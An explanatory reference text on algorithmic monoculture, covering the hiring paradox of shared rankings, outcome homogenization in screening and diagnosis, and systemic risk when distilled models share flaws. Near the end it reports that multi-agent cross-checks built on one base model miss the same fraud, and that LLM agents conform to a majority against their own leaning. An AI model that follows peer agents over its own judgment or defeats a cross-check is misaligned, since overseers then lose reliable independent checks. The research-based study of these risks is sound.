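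## Why a better shared algorithm can make everyone worse off

Companies that all adopt the same algorithm can end up worse off than if each had kept its own, even when the shared one is more accurate and never breaks down. The loss is small in the simplest model of this effect, and arises only when companies compete for something scarce, such as job candidates. The argument compares monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or closely related algorithms, with polyculture, in which they rely on independently built ones. It applies whether the models are alike because of distillation or for some other reason.

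### Two firms and one shared ranking

The standard model comes from *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021). Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. A candidate is worth the same to either firm, but neither knows how much, so each follows a ranking, either a private one from its own recruiters or one sold by a vendor. The private rankings are independent of each other. The vendor's ranking is more accurate, but every customer gets the same list. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

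Sharing an algorithm hurts the firm that hires second. If both firms follow the vendor's list, the second firm always gets the vendor's second choice. With its own list, it would get its own first choice, unless the rival had just hired that person. Similarly, a committee with two posts to fill can hire the top two names on today's list, or hire one and rank the rest afresh tomorrow. Under many models of error, ranking again is better.

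Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that sharing can hurt both firms whenever the rankings meet two conditions:

- Preference for the first position. Take two independent rankings of equal accuracy that disagree about who is best. The first choice on either list is still worth more, on average, than the second choice on that list. In symbols, E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0, where π₁ and π₂ are the values of the top two candidates on one list and σ₁ is the value of the top candidate on the other.
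- Preference for weaker competition. The firm that hires second does better, on average, if the firm ahead of it used a less accurate ranking.

A rival with poor judgment obviously leaves better people behind. Preference for the first position is less obvious, because the disagreement is a sign that the first choice may be wrong.

Under these conditions, however accurate the private rankings are, there is a more accurate shared ranking that each firm does better by adopting, whatever the other does. Yet both firms would do better if neither adopted it. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows every driver because each one gains by taking it.

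Let F be the expected value of the first firm's hire and G the expected value of the second's, with S for the shared ranking and P for a private one. For example, G(S,P) is the expected value of the second firm's hire when the first firm uses the shared ranking and the second uses its private one. Each firm hires first half the time, so the expected value of its hire is the average of an F and a G.

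1. Suppose the shared ranking is only as accurate as a private one, and the rival uses it. Preference for the first position then makes a private ranking the better choice: F(P) + G(S,P) > F(S) + G(S,S).
2. Suppose instead that the shared ranking is almost perfect. Now the inequality points the other way.
3. These values change smoothly with accuracy, so somewhere in between the two sides are equal: F(S) + G(S,S) = F(P) + G(S,P). The left side is also the total for both firms when both share.
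4. If neither shares, the total is F(P) + G(P,P). At the point of equality the shared ranking is more accurate than a private one, so preference for weaker competition makes G(P,P) larger than G(S,P). Staying private therefore gives the higher total.
5. Make the shared ranking very slightly more accurate. A firm whose rival shares now strictly prefers to share too, but the total is still lower than if neither did.

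A firm also gains by switching to the shared algorithm when its rival keeps using a private ranking, because its new list is more accurate and still independent of the rival's. Both firms therefore adopt the shared algorithm.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example were calculated for this reference. Three candidates are worth 3, 2 and 1. The rankings follow the Mallows model, in which a ranking's probability is proportional to φ raised to the number of pairs in the wrong order, so a lower φ means a more accurate ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan use the reciprocal of this φ, so their 2 is 0.50 here. In this example, φ is 0.50 for private rankings and 0.46 for the shared one.

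When φ is 0.50, the correct order has weight 1, the two orders with one mistake have weight 0.5 each, the two with two mistakes have 0.25 each, and the reversed order has 0.125. These weights add up to 2.625, so a private ranking is entirely correct 38% of the time (1/2.625). It puts the best candidate first 57.1% of the time, compared with 59.8% for the shared ranking. The table gives the expected value of a firm's hire, averaged over hiring first and second.

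| | Rival stays private | Rival shares |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stays private | 2.241 | 2.229 |
| Firm shares | 2.277 | 2.236 |

In both columns the firm does better by sharing, so both firms share and get 2.236 each, when they could have had 2.241. The firm that hires first gains from the more accurate list, rising from 2.429 to 2.472. The firm that hires second loses more, falling from 2.054 to 2.000, because the first firm has already hired the top candidate on the list they share.

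The loss is about 0.006 per firm, or a quarter of one percent. With these candidates and private rankings, the paradox appears only if the shared ranking puts the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time, and the loss stays below half a percent throughout that range. If the shared ranking is less accurate, a firm whose rival uses it prefers to keep its private one, and if it is more accurate, both firms gain from sharing.

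### How general the effect is

The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples are also small. With three firms and four candidates whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each firm gets about 0.551 when all share an algorithm and 0.552 when none do. With two firms, three candidates and Gaussian errors, they found a loss of about 4%, but the candidates' values were centered on zero, which inflates percentages. Subtracting 2 from every value in the worked example leaves every firm's choice and the absolute loss unchanged, but raises the percentage loss from 0.25% to 2.3%. If a bad hire costs more than it produces, sharing can even turn a positive total into a negative one.

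The effect also depends on the kind of errors in the rankings. Under the Mallows model, it always occurs at some accuracy of the shared ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan also proved that it occurs with three candidates whose scores contain Gaussian or Laplacian noise (Laplacian noise produces large errors more often). With 15 candidates and Laplacian noise, preference for the first position can fail, and a firm may then do better by copying its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate independent one.

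Under another common model, Plackett–Luce, sharing makes no difference. The model builds a list by drawing one candidate at a time, with better candidates more likely to be drawn. After the first firm takes the top candidate, the rest of the list is as good as a fresh draw, so a private list gives the second firm no advantage. A firm should then use the most accurate ranking it can get.

### Many firms and many applicants

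The gap can be much wider in a large market. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market in which every applicant has a true value, but firms see only that value plus random noise. Under monoculture, all firms see the same noisy score, while under polyculture each firm's score has its own noise. Applicants have random preferences among firms, and the market settles into a stable matching, in which no firm and applicant would both prefer each other to their current matches. Every firm ends up with the same cutoff and makes an offer to everyone above it, and applicants take the offer they like best.

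One of Peng and Garg's simulations has true values spread evenly from 0 to 1, noise spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, and jobs for half the applicants. In a very large market of this kind, the cutoff under monoculture is 0.5, and an applicant's chance of getting a job equals their true value. An applicant with a true value of 0.9 has a 10% chance of getting no job, and one with a true value of 0.2 has a 20% chance of getting one, however many firms there are. The average true value of those hired is 0.67, compared with 0.75 under perfect information and 0.50 under a lottery.

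Under polyculture, an applicant needs only one score above the cutoff, so only their best score matters. With many firms, nearly everyone gets at least one very lucky score, with noise close to the maximum of 0.5. Because luck raises nearly everyone's best score by about the same amount, the applicants with the highest best scores are those with the highest true values. Peng and Garg proved that as the number of firms grows, the market comes to hire only the best applicants, even if each firm's own scores are far noisier than the shared algorithm's.

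That result requires noise in which extreme errors are rare. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that Peng and Garg later proved the opposite for heavy-tailed noise, in which extreme errors are more common. An applicant's best score then depends mostly on luck, so polyculture with many firms amounts to picking people at random.

Applicants, unlike firms, can gain from monoculture on average. The number of jobs is fixed, so the same number of people find work either way. But under monoculture, anyone who scores above the shared cutoff gets an offer from every firm and can take their favorite, while under polyculture many people settle for a firm further down their list. However, sending out more applications helps much more under polyculture, because each one is another chance at a lucky score.

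Kim and colleagues tested these predictions by having real language models rank résumés in simulated job markets. As the theory predicts, the applicants whom people had rated highest were less likely to find a job when all firms used the same model than when firms used different models. But firms did best when each used a recent model from one of five developers. Those models' errors were more correlated than those of a random mix, but their greater accuracy outweighed the lost diversity. The theory's predictions for applicants also held. With one shared model, applicants got jobs at firms they ranked higher, and sending 30 applications instead of one about doubled their chance of a job, compared with about a sevenfold increase when firms ranked people at random.

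All of these models assume that firms can move smoothly down the list as candidates are taken. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025) drops that assumption. In its model, firms choose whom to interview at the same time and can interview only a limited number. Suppose ten firms have one interview slot each and see the same scores. If they all interview the top scorer, they make at most one hire between them and waste nine interviews. If they had interviewed ten different people, they might have hired most of them. When there are few interview slots relative to applicants, the loss from naively following the list grows in proportion to the number of firms, which makes it far larger than the quarter of a percent above.

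Firms can avoid most of this waste by skipping candidates whom rivals are likely to pursue. One firm might interview the top tenth and the third tenth of applicants and leave out the second. Baek and colleagues found that when firms behave this way, the outcome is close to the best a central planner could arrange. But to do this, a firm has to know how many others are pursuing the same person. Its own hiring history doesn't help much, since it could need hundreds of observations just to tell which of two groups of applicants is the better choice. The vendor could publish this information, because it sees every customer's activity.

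### A limit on the loss

In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg (not Jon, Raghavan's co-author), Sinanaj and Tardos (2025) limit how much value self-interested firms can lose in the original hiring model. They allow any number of firms and any mixture of shared and private rankings. In an equilibrium, no firm gains by changing its choice alone. Even in the worst equilibrium, the total value of the hires is at least half of what the best possible combination of choices would produce.

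The proof starts with the people firms would hire under the best combination. In the equilibrium, firms earlier in the queue have already hired some of them. If these people account for at least half of the best total, the equilibrium total, which includes them, is also at least half. Otherwise, more than half of the value lies in people who are still available when the firm that would have hired them gets its turn. If each firm switched alone to its choice in the best combination, the expected values from these separate switches would add up to at least that much. No firm gains by switching in an equilibrium, so the equilibrium total must be at least as high.

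No bound below 2 holds in general, because Kleinberg and colleagues constructed a case in which the ratio approaches 2 as the number of firms grows. In it, two candidates have nearly equal value and everyone else has none. One ranking always puts the better of the two first but orders the rest at random, while the other puts both near the top. Every firm picks the first ranking, so the second good candidate almost certainly goes unhired. But both rankings are shared, so the example is about choosing the wrong shared ranking. It is not evidence that using a shared ranking instead of private ones could reduce total value by close to half.

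The limit depends on two assumptions. No candidate can have a negative value, and for any two candidates and any two places on the list, the correct order must be at least as probable as the wrong one. Random errors usually satisfy the second assumption, but a systematic bias against some group does not. If the wrong order can be up to twice as probable as the right one, the limit rises from 2 to 5. With no restriction on bias, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

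Language models may well break this second assumption. For example, *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) found that post-training made models' hiring choices more alike and made most of the models less favorable to older applicants.

### Combining many algorithms into one

Hedden and Raghavan argue that the usual comparison is unfair to monoculture. A hundred firms with independent scores have a hundred pieces of information about each applicant between them, while a single algorithm of the same quality provides only one. Monoculture would look better if the vendor combined all hundred scores into one ranking, called an ensemble, and sold that.

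In Peng and Garg's model, such an ensemble can match polyculture by giving each applicant the highest score that any of the separate algorithms gave them. An applicant's highest score determines whether they get a job under polyculture, so the same people would find work. The vendor can usually do better by averaging the scores. If 25 independent scores each have Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the noise in their average has a standard deviation of 0.1.

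Hedden and Raghavan checked this in simulations with 1,000 candidates, both when firms hired in turn and when they hired at the same time. The ensemble chose the best candidates in every case, polyculture was close behind, and a single ordinary algorithm did noticeably worse. Polyculture beat the single algorithm here because it drew on more information, which a shared ranking can also use.

Hedden and Raghavan find another objection more compelling, that a single algorithm may stop learning. If a good candidate makes a poor first impression, an algorithm that always recommends the best-looking option may never try that person again. With several separate algorithms, the candidate is likely to make a better first impression on at least one. Hedden and Raghavan proved that when everyone always picks the option that looks best, independent groups are more likely than one group sharing all its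 information to produce enough evidence, over a long period, to identify the better of two options.

Competition for the same candidates reduces this problem because firms that cannot all hire the favorite have to try others. In simulations of repeated hiring from 100 candidates, polyculture still did better than an ordinary shared algorithm. An ensemble made much better hires than either and learned about as much as polyculture. Real platforms also experiment on purpose by sometimes showing users results that look slightly worse.

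The main weakness of the ensemble argument is practical, as Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge. To combine the judgments of every firm's hiring managers, a vendor would have to ask all of them about every applicant, which could defeat the purpose of having an algorithm. An ensemble also needs scores with different errors. If the errors of the 25 scores had a correlation of 0.39, like those of Kohli's nine AI judges, averaging would reduce the noise from 0.5 to only about 0.32. But correlated errors also remove much of polyculture's advantage. Hedden and Raghavan note that human recruiters share biases too, such as overrating attractive candidates, so these models overstate how well the alternative to AI works by assuming independent private rankings.

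### What changes when the models are distilled

The theorem concerns two firms that use the identical list, but two students of the same teacher are only noisy copies. In the worked example, suppose each firm uses a student as accurate as the shared ranking, and the second student reproduces the first one's list in some share of cases and otherwise makes an independent one. If the lists were always independent, each firm would get 2.264, compared with 2.241 from private rankings. The firms are worse off than with private rankings only if the second student copies the first one's list at least 80% of the time. Below that, the gain in accuracy outweighs the harm from correlation.

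Real students will not divide neatly into copying and independence, but the calculation suggests that moderate correlation isn't enough to produce the paradox when the models are better than what they replace. Gorbett and colleagues found moderate error correlations, of about 0.3, between models from different families. Students of one teacher might have higher correlations, though nobody has measured them in hiring.

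The effects of partial correlation are clearer for applicants. *Correlation of rankings in matching markets* (Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski, 2025) models college admissions with any degree of correlation between the colleges' rankings. More students get into their first choice as correlation rises. Because the change is gradual, noisy copies should have a weaker version of the effect that identical rankings have. The paper does not examine whether higher correlation leads colleges to admit better students, which is the question that matters for the theorem.

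Distillation also makes it harder for firms to protect themselves. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, a firm knows whether it is buying the same ranking as its rival. Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to limit the damage, because a firm that finds an independent source of information can hire good people whom everyone else has overlooked. But a company that switches to another developer's model to get independent judgments may unknowingly buy one distilled from the model it was trying to avoid, and it might not discover this from its own results for a long time. Public records of which models learned from which would help buyers, even if the correlation between the models stayed the same.

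The argument also applies only where one user's choice reduces what is left for others. Hiring meets this condition because two firms can't both employ the same person full-time. Much of what people ask of AI models doesn't meet it. Students can all use the same correct proof, for example, so a better shared model gives them all better answers. The loss could still appear outside hiring, such as among investors looking for underpriced companies or drug developers choosing compounds to patent.

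*Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) models creative work in which producers use AI to make content and earn less when others make the same thing. Raghavan illustrates this with Scattergories, a word game in which players might have to name a fish beginning with S and score only if nobody else gives the same answer. If all the players use the same chatbot and it gives each of them "salmon," nobody scores. In the model, stronger competition pushes producers toward more varied content, but still less varied than would be best for the group. When Raghavan had language models play the game, the best model depended on how many others were playing, and weaker models could still attract some users because they gave different answers.

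Raghavan concludes that homogenization from generative AI is unlikely to last in markets that reward novelty. This conclusion assumes that users get more variety by switching models than by rewording a prompt. Raghavan's experiments support that assumption, but in *Artificial Hivemind* different models' answers were about as alike as one model's answers to different wordings. If distillation brings models closer together, switching will help even less.

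AI agents that make the choices themselves may also fail to respond to the incentive to choose differently. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) had people and language models play coordination games, some of which paid players to differ from one another. According to *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), people did differ when paid to, but the language models' choices stayed about as similar as before. In that second paper's simulated freight market, AI agents choosing carriers all favored the same ones on the first day. Whether this lasted depended on the market's rules, because prices, capacity and ratings reacted to their choices. A carrier that everyone picks can fill up or raise its prices, which gives even very similar agents a reason to go elsewhere.

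## When the same people are failed by every system

The hiring theorem concerns what firms lose when they share an algorithm. The people being judged face a different risk, because every system may fail the same person. A person rejected by one lender can try another, but that doesn't help if all the lenders' models make the same mistake. Studies of deployed systems have found such joint failures well above the rate expected by chance. Whether more people go without something they need as a result depends largely on whether its supply is fixed.

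### A ratio for joint failure

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, named this problem outcome homogenization and proposed a way to measure it. For each person, let Fᵢ be 1 if system *i* fails them and 0 if it doesn't. A failure can be a wrong answer or a rejection, depending on the setting. With *k* systems, the measure is

H = E[F₁ · F₂ · … · Fₖ] / (E[F₁] · E[F₂] · … · E[Fₖ]).

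H is the share of people whom every system fails, divided by the share every system would fail if their failures were independent. It is 1 when joint failures are as common as they would be by chance, and higher when the systems tend to fail the same people.

Suppose three companies' screening systems each reject 20% of applicants. If their decisions were independent, all three would reject the same 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of applicants. If all three actually reject the same 8%, H is 8% / 0.8% = 10. If the systems were identical, they would all reject the same 20%, and H would be 25.

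That maximum depends on how often the systems fail. If each rejected half of all applicants, H could not exceed 4, even if the systems were identical. So a high H may reflect rare failures as well as similar systems. With two systems, H is the false-agreement rate divided by the rate expected by chance, so it rises with the correlation between their errors.

### Sharing data and sharing models

Bommasani and colleagues used this measure to test the component-sharing hypothesis, which holds that systems built from the same parts will fail the same people more often. They first tested shared training data. Using US census records, they trained three models to predict whether a person had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. In one version, all three models learned from the same people, while in the other, each learned from a separate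 sample of the same size. They ran a similar test on 1,000 German credit contracts.

Sharing the data generally raised H, though there were exceptions. The models' error rates were nearly the same in both versions, so testing each model separately would not have revealed the change in H. In the census data, H was higher for individuals than for racial groups, where it stayed close to 1. An audit that only compares racial groups could miss people whom every model fails.

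The gap between shared and separate samples closed as the samples grew, because two large samples from one population contain much the same information. Developers may therefore gain little diversity by each collecting their own copy of the web.

Sharing a model gave mixed results. The researchers built systems to spot earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. They trained some from scratch and built others on CLIP, a general image model, either fine-tuning all of its weights or leaving them unchanged and training a simple classifier on top. They expected the systems that shared the most weights to fail on the same people most often. Instead, H was highest for the systems trained from scratch, lower for those with a classifier on top of CLIP, and lowest for the fine-tuned ones. The researchers guess that the systems trained from scratch learned quirks of the celebrity photographs,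 and that CLIP's broader training protected against this.

In text tasks using the language model RoBERTa, keeping the model's weights fixed again produced more homogenization than fine-tuning them, this time measured across gender groups. But a method that changed less than 0.1% of the weights produced about as little homogenization as full fine-tuning, so the number of shared weights is a poor predictor of how similar the failures will be.

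A company can distill another company's model without access to its training data or weights, but the teacher's outputs can still carry its mistakes. If a teacher wrongly marks down applicants with career breaks, students with different base models may learn to do the same. Suppose three students each fail 10% of people, and half of those failures come from their common teacher. At least 5% of people are then failed by all three, compared with 0.1% if the failures were independent, so H, the ratio of the two rates, is about 50.

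Neither experiment tested this. The data-sharing result makes it plausible, because the teacher's answers become training data for every student. The CLIP result suggests that each developer's later training could undo some of the effect, and that avoiding a common teacher may not help much if everyone then trains on the same narrow dataset. A direct test would give the same cases to students of one teacher and to students of different teachers, and compare H between the two groups.

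### Commercial systems from 2020 to 2022

The first broad measurement of deployed systems predates today's chatbots. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) used an audit of commercial services from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Baidu. The services recognized emotions in faces, identified spoken commands or judged whether a text was positive or negative. The audit tested three services on each of 11 datasets, and on every dataset they failed together more often than chance would predict.

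The table gives five of the datasets. The last three columns are calculated from the published error rates.

| Dataset | Error rates of the three services | All three wrong | Expected by chance | H | Share of the best service's errors that all three made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXPW (faces) | 27%, 35%, 38% | 18.1% | 3.6% | 5 | 67% |
| DIGIT (speech) | 22%, 26%, 47% | 12.9% | 2.7% | 5 | 59% |
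| AMNIST (speech) | 1.5%, 1.5%, 4.3% | 0.2% | 0.001% | about 200 | 13% |
| IMDB (text) | 14%, 22%, 48% | 4.3% | 1.4% | 3 | 32% |
| WAIMAI (text) | 11%, 15%, 18% | 6.5% | 0.3% | 22 | 59% |

AMNIST has by far the highest H, but users failed by the best service could usually find another that worked. On DIGIT, H was only 5, yet switching would not have helped most such users. The last column is more useful than H for someone deciding whether to try a second service.

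Better models did little for the people whom every service failed. When a service improved from one year to the next, an average of only 10% of its newly correct answers were on cases that both of its rivals got wrong, even though those cases made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's service began to correctly classify 78 WAIMAI reviews that both rivals had misclassified, but it also began to misclassify 78 others that both rivals were already getting wrong.

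Systems may fail on the same cases partly because those cases are hard. On one set of faces, joint failures were more common when human labelers disagreed about the emotion, but they also occurred when the labelers all agreed. Toups and colleagues estimate that difficulty alone would explain the results only if about a quarter of cases were roughly 3.5 times as hard as average. They could not test whether the services shared data or components, because the companies disclosed too little.

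### Four million job applications

A later study, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), measured rejections in real hiring using records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play a set of online games. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The models recommended 58.2% of applicants on average, and employers were unlikely to consider the rest.

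Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. Among those who applied to ten, 4% got none. If each position had independently rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8%, the figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. That comparison is rough because people who apply widely may choose more selective positions. The researchers also calculated a baseline from the rejection rates of the actual positions, and the share of people rejected by every position exceeded it for every number of applications they examined.

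They contrast this with an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented résumés to 108 large American companies. Joint rejections in that experiment closely matched what independent decisions would produce. The researchers suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may be a feature of centralized screening. But the economists designed their résumés to be about equally appealing, which removes a major reason for employers to agree. Real applicants differ in ability, and even independent recruiters would tend to reject the weakest ones. The pymetrics data contain no separate measure of ability, so they can't show how many joint rejections were mistakes.

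The models also judged people on much the same evidence. Applicants could take the games only once every 330 days, and pymetrics reused their results for each new application. Playing badly once could therefore count against someone for most of a year, even at companies that used different models.

Because pymetrics could rerun its models, the researchers also checked what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere. They scored 939 applicants with 495 models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But nobody applies to 495 positions. When the simulation included only models that had also judged applicants to the same jobs, applicants needed 25 applications to get their chance of being rejected by every model below 0.1%. If the models' decisions had been independent, 10 applications would have been enough.

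The records also show how a vendor's averages can hide harm to a group. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But 10.6% of individual positions had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications.

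### Language models as screeners

The pymetrics models were small classifiers, but employers can now ask a language model to read résumés. Kim and colleagues simulated this with 20 models from Meta, Mistral, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. Each model rated 60 real résumés against 30 real job descriptions. In each simulated market, all the firms were filling the same kind of job, and each interviewed the 15 applicants whose résumés its model rated highest.

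If 20 firms had picked their interviewees at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have received no interview. When the firms used a random mix of the language models, about 20% received none. That share was somewhat higher when the firms chose only from one company's models, or only from each company's latest. When all the firms used the same model, they interviewed the same 15 people, and the other 75% of applicants received no interview.

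Using several models therefore left out far fewer people than using one, but still far more than independent choices would have. Some of the 20% may have been left out for good reason, because all the firms in a market had the same job description, and a résumé that fits one such job poorly will fit the others poorly too.

### Why exclusion everywhere might be wrong

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) ask whether a bad algorithm wrongs the people it rejects. They begin with a single employer whose screening tool relies on something irrelevant, such as a liking for puns. The criterion is arbitrary because it doesn't help the employer find good staff. But they argue that employers don't generally owe it to applicants to pursue their own interests efficiently. A foolish hiring rule mainly hurts the employer, and the applicant can go elsewhere. Racial discrimination does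 wrong the applicant, but for reasons other than arbitrariness.

The argument changes when many employers use the same tool. Suppose the few Williams College graduates in a tool's training data happened to be bad employees, and the tool learned to reject everyone from Williams. If most employers use it, those graduates are shut out of much of the job market. Creel and Hellman hold that a harm this serious needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none. Even an accurate rule may not have a good enough justification if its only merit is that it suits the companies. The wrong is more serious when a person loses more opportunities, or more important ones.

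Creel and Hellman also warn that breaking up a dominant vendor may not be enough, since competitors that train on similar data can reject the same people. They recommend randomization instead. Suppose ten of 1,000 applicants are qualified, and two equally accurate models each find nine of them, with the first missing Alice and the second missing Juan. If every employer uses the first model, Alice never gets an interview. If employers choose between the two models at random for each decision, both Alice and Juan will get some interviews, with little or no loss to the employers.

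### When the number of jobs is fixed

Hedden and Raghavan reply that, as in Peng and Garg's model, a shared algorithm leaves no more people without jobs than separate ones do. Rejection by one firm doesn't imply rejection by the next, because the first firm's favorites are no longer available. If two firms take turns hiring one of three candidates, a given candidate has a one in three chance of being left jobless, whether the firms share a random ranking (2 of 6 cases) or use two independent ones (12 of 36).

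They also doubt that an interview is worth much to someone who doesn't get the job. This undercuts Kim and colleagues' 20% figure, which counts people who got no interviews. When Kim and colleagues simulated hiring itself, 30 firms each hired one of 60 applicants, so half got no job whichever models the firms used.

A defender of the exclusion argument could answer that the same people might lose every time. Ten people each jobless for one year in ten are better off than one person jobless for all ten. Hedden and Raghavan respond that separate algorithms can also keep rejecting the same person. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A, so the firms hire A and C. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, they again hire A and C, and B is still out of work.

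This example shows that the same people can keep losing even when the algorithms are separate, but not how often that happens in practice. Hedden and Raghavan expect a decent algorithm to respond when people gain credentials or do well in a job, but for 330 days the pymetrics games gave applicants no chance to benefit from such improvements. Hedden and Raghavan's argument about how many people go without work is convincing, but it doesn't settle how long the same people go without it.

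### When the number of places can change

Loans are a harder case for this reply. Hedden and Raghavan argue that credit is roughly fixed too, since lenders have a limited amount to lend and borrowers can take on only so much debt. But a bank that turns someone down can buy bonds with the money instead of lending it to another applicant. If banks approve anyone above a fixed score, the number of loans depends on how much the banks' models agree.

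Suppose three banks' models each reject 20% of the people who would repay and approve 20% of those who would default. If the models are identical, 20% of good borrowers can't get a loan anywhere, compared with only 0.8% if the models' errors are independent. But independent errors also raise the share of bad borrowers who can get a loan from 20% to 49%. Banks would probably respond to the extra defaults by tightening their standards. In this example, that would reduce the good borrowers' gain but not eliminate it.

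Content moderation has the same trade-off but no limit on places, since a post that stays up on one platform doesn't take space from a post on another. If several platforms used moderation models distilled from one teacher, they could all remove a harmless post that the teacher misread. With independent models, at least one platform would probably leave it up, but harmful posts would also have more chances to stay up.

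The fixed-jobs reply doesn't apply to medical advice, because a correct diagnosis for one patient doesn't prevent another from getting one. Toups and colleagues studied 656 images of skin lesions that two AI models and two dermatologists had judged as malignant or benign. The two models misjudged the same images more often than chance would predict. So did the two dermatologists, and their errors overlapped more than the models' did, so replacing human doctors with models would not necessarily make joint failures more common. But the models' joint failures were concentrated among patients with the darkest skin, where they were 8.2 percentage points above the chance rate, compared with 1.5 points below it for patients with the lightest skin. The dermatologists' overlap did not vary significantly with skin tone.

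A second opinion also works differently in medicine. A borrower needs only one bank to say yes, but a patient who gets one right diagnosis and one wrong one may not know which to believe. The disagreement is still useful because it gives the patient a reason to ask for a biopsy. If both diagnostic models learned the same mistake from one teacher model, they would agree, and the patient might not ask for the biopsy.

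## Whether lost diversity raises systemic risk

As AI models become more alike, more of them fail at the same time, even if each one fails no more often. This raises the chance of a failure large enough to disrupt a whole market or public service. Whether overall risk rises depends on how much more harm failures do when they happen together than when the same number are spread out. Experiments and simulations show several ways similar models can fail together, but few test whether distillation is the cause.

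### Twenty models and one flaw

Suppose 20 companies each release a model, and each model has a 5% chance of a hidden flaw. If the companies work separately, the flaws are independent. Now suppose all 20 models are students of one teacher, which has a 5% chance of a flaw that every student would inherit.

| | Independent flaws | One inherited flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of flawed models | 1 | 1 |
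| Chance that at least one is flawed | 64% | 5% |
| Chance that at least five are flawed | 0.3% | 5% |
| Chance that all 20 are flawed | practically zero | 5% |

The average number of flawed models is 20 × 0.05 = 1 whether or not the flaws are related, because it is the sum of the individual chances. Correlation raises the variance, from 0.95 when the flaws are independent to 19 when either all the models inherit the flaw or none do.

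Real students would inherit only some of their teacher's flaws. But if about half of each model's 5% risk of failure came from the teacher, all 20 would still fail together about 2.5% of the time, and adding more students of the same teacher would not lower that rate.

### When failing together is worse

A shared flaw and equally likely independent flaws do the same damage on average if each flawed model does the same amount of damage however many others fail. A shared flaw is worse when the total harm grows faster than the number of failures. Suppose a flaw makes a trading program sell its shares in a panic, and each such sale lowers the price by 1%. One flawed program would lose 1%, while twenty would lose 20% each, making their total loss 400 times as large.

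If harm grows with the square of the number of failures, and a single failure counts as 1, the average harm is 1.95 when flaws are independent and 20 when they are inherited from the teacher. A more reliable teacher could offset this difference, but its chance of a flaw would have to fall from 5% to about 0.5%.

Shared flaws are also worse when systems back each other up. If a hospital checks drug doses with two models and each has a 5% chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is 0.25% if the flaws are independent and 5% if they come from one teacher.

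Sometimes a shared flaw is less risky than independent flaws. Suppose 20 contractors' models all handle the same confidential file, and each model has a 5% chance of having a flaw that would make it leak the file. The chance of a leak is 64% if the flaws are independent, but only 5% if the models either all have the flaw or all lack it. Shared ancestry might also let auditors find a flaw in many models with one audit.

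### Backups and cross-checks

Companies increasingly use several AI agents on one task, partly so that the agents can catch one another's mistakes. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a report by the Australian research group Gradient Institute, describes how this check can fail when the agents share a base model. In its hypothetical example, a bank's fraud detection system has five agents with different jobs, all fine-tuned from one base model. Fraudsters start using a phrasing that the base model misreads. All five agents miss the fraud, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. A sixth agent built on the same base model would probably miss it too.

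Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* adds that agents built on different companies' models can have the same problem. Its main evidence is Kim and colleagues' finding that even models from different developers often give the same wrong answer. It advises companies to treat unanimous agreement in new or ambiguous situations as a possible warning sign, and to add checks that work differently, such as fixed rules or human review. Agreement alone is a weak warning, since agents also agree when a case is easy. A company could learn more by planting known frauds and counting how many get past every agent.

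The most direct evidence on distillation comes from *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026), which found that groups of language models shared more of their weaknesses after training on the same teacher's outputs than before.

### Agents that follow the majority

Agents can also come to agree by reading one another's output. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) tested this with groups of 50 copies of one model, which chose between two opinions. At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw a list of the others' current opinions and picked one to support. The agents could not argue and had no memory of earlier steps. The study covered nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, such as renewable energy versus fossil fuels.

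Nearly all the results fitted one formula. If *m* is the balance of opinion, from −1 when everyone supports B to 1 when everyone supports A, the chance that the next agent picks A is

P = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and *h* is the model's own leaning toward A.

With illustrative values of β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent in an evenly split group picks A 69% of the time. But if only 5 of the 50 agents support A, *m* is −0.8 and the next agent picks A only 8% of the time. That is less than the 10% who already support A, so the minority tends to shrink, and the group settles on B even though every member leans toward A. With a stronger leaning of h = 0.4, the next agent picks A 17% of the time, and support for A recovers.

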